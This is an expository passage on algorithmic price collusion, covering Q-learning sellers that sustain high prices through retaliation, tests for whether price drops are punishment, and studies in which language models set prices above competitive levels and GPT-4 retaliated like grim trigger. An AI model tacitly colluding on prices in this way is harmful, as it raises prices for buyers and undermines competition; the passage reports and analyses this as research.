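Pricing programs are easier to test than firms because a researcher can force a program to deviate and watch the response. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using simulated sellers that ran Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of its long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the last round's prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just made plus the discounted value of its new situation. It has no instruction to collude and does not communicate with its rivals.

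The simulated sellers ended up charging prices above the competitive level. When Calvano and colleagues made one of them cut its price for a single round, the other retaliated by cutting its price too. Both then gradually raised their prices back to their earlier levels.

Programs with such a short memory can still punish for several rounds because sellers have many prices to choose from, and the last price can serve as a counter. A person who recalls only one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma has just two actions to choose from and cannot count rounds this way. The following invented rule shows how a price can serve as a counter.

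| Prices in the last round | Price that both charge next |
|---|---|
| Both 10 | 10 |
| Unequal | 4 |
| Both 4 | 6 |
| Both 6 | 8 |
| Both 8 | 10 |

If one seller undercuts a price of 10, both charge 4, then 6, then 8, and then 10 again. The retaliation lasts three rounds, although the sellers base each price only on the previous round. The harshest round comes first, which helps deter impatient sellers because they give most weight to the earliest losses.

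Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward-punishment schemes*, object that such a pattern need not be punishment. The objection is plausible because of how Q-learning works. A forced price cut puts the programs in a situation they have rarely faced since settling on high prices. Their estimates for that situation may be poor ones left over from early in learning, when they were still experimenting. Prices would then fall because the programs respond badly to unfamiliar prices, and recover as the programs return to familiar ones.

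Researchers could test whether pricing programs are punishing cheating by forcing one seller to raise its price. A higher price doesn't harm the rival, so if prices also fall after the increase, the programs are probably not responding to cheating. The test isn't decisive, though, because a limited retaliation strategy can also treat a price increase as a deviation.

The one-shot deviation test applies regardless of where a response came from. A leftover response may keep prices high by making undercutting unprofitable, but it fails the test if the seller that cuts its price in return would earn more by not doing so. The deterrent is then effective but not credible, and a rival that learned faster could exploit the programs.

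People tend to see punishment in ambiguous data. In the experiments of *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, subjects received records of play and had to work out which strategies had produced them. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, subjects tended to infer one that punishes. A fall in price after a deviation can also look like punishment, so it needs to be checked against other strategies that could explain it before anyone calls it retaliation.

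Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved that a learning program can acquire limited retaliation in a simpler game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives broad conditions under which a Q-learning program that plays against itself moves from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that retaliates for one round and then cooperates again. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for this strategy among people and did not find it. The proof does not cover two firms whose programs learn separately, because a program that plays against itself always has a partner that changes exactly as it does.

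### Language models

Language models start with what they absorbed from text, so they do not have to learn a strategy by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let such models set prices for competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Analysis of the models' behaviour in situations that had not arisen during play suggested that concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices.

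That result is more about deterrence than retaliation. A seller that avoids price cuts because it fears a price war may expect the war to last one round or forever. Prices stay high in either case, so we can't infer from them which length the seller expects.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, that GPT-4 kept defecting in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma after the other player had defected only once, as grim trigger would. The researchers could change its behaviour by giving it more information about the other player. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so its lack of forgiveness is weak evidence about programs that firms might use today. Its sensitivity to instructions is more likely to matter, since a firm may unintentionally set the length of its program's retaliation through a phrase in a prompt.

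### Length and return

In this evidence, punishment for a fixed number of rounds is rare. A few experimental subjects chose it, no cartel has been shown to use it, and the programs that retaliated for several rounds raised their prices again in steps. When retaliation ended, it was usually in response to something the players could observe: the other player's cooperation under tit-for-tat, the last pair of prices for the programs, and a new agreement for some bromine producers.

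These methods have a practical advantage over counting rounds. Players who count can fall out of step, while a price or action that both players can see gives them a common starting point in every round. But a visible signal is not enough to guarantee that retaliation ends, because players using tit-for-tat can see each other's actions and still retaliate endlessly.

The three kinds of evidence differ more on how long punishment lasts. In the laboratory, people commonly plan to punish for one round or for the rest of the match, and errors lead them to wait before punishing at all. Cartels' disciplinary wars were short in the one industry where a historian has distinguished them from bargaining. Simulated sellers took several rounds to recover, but the learning process produced that length, and nobody has shown that it is the minimum needed for deterrence.
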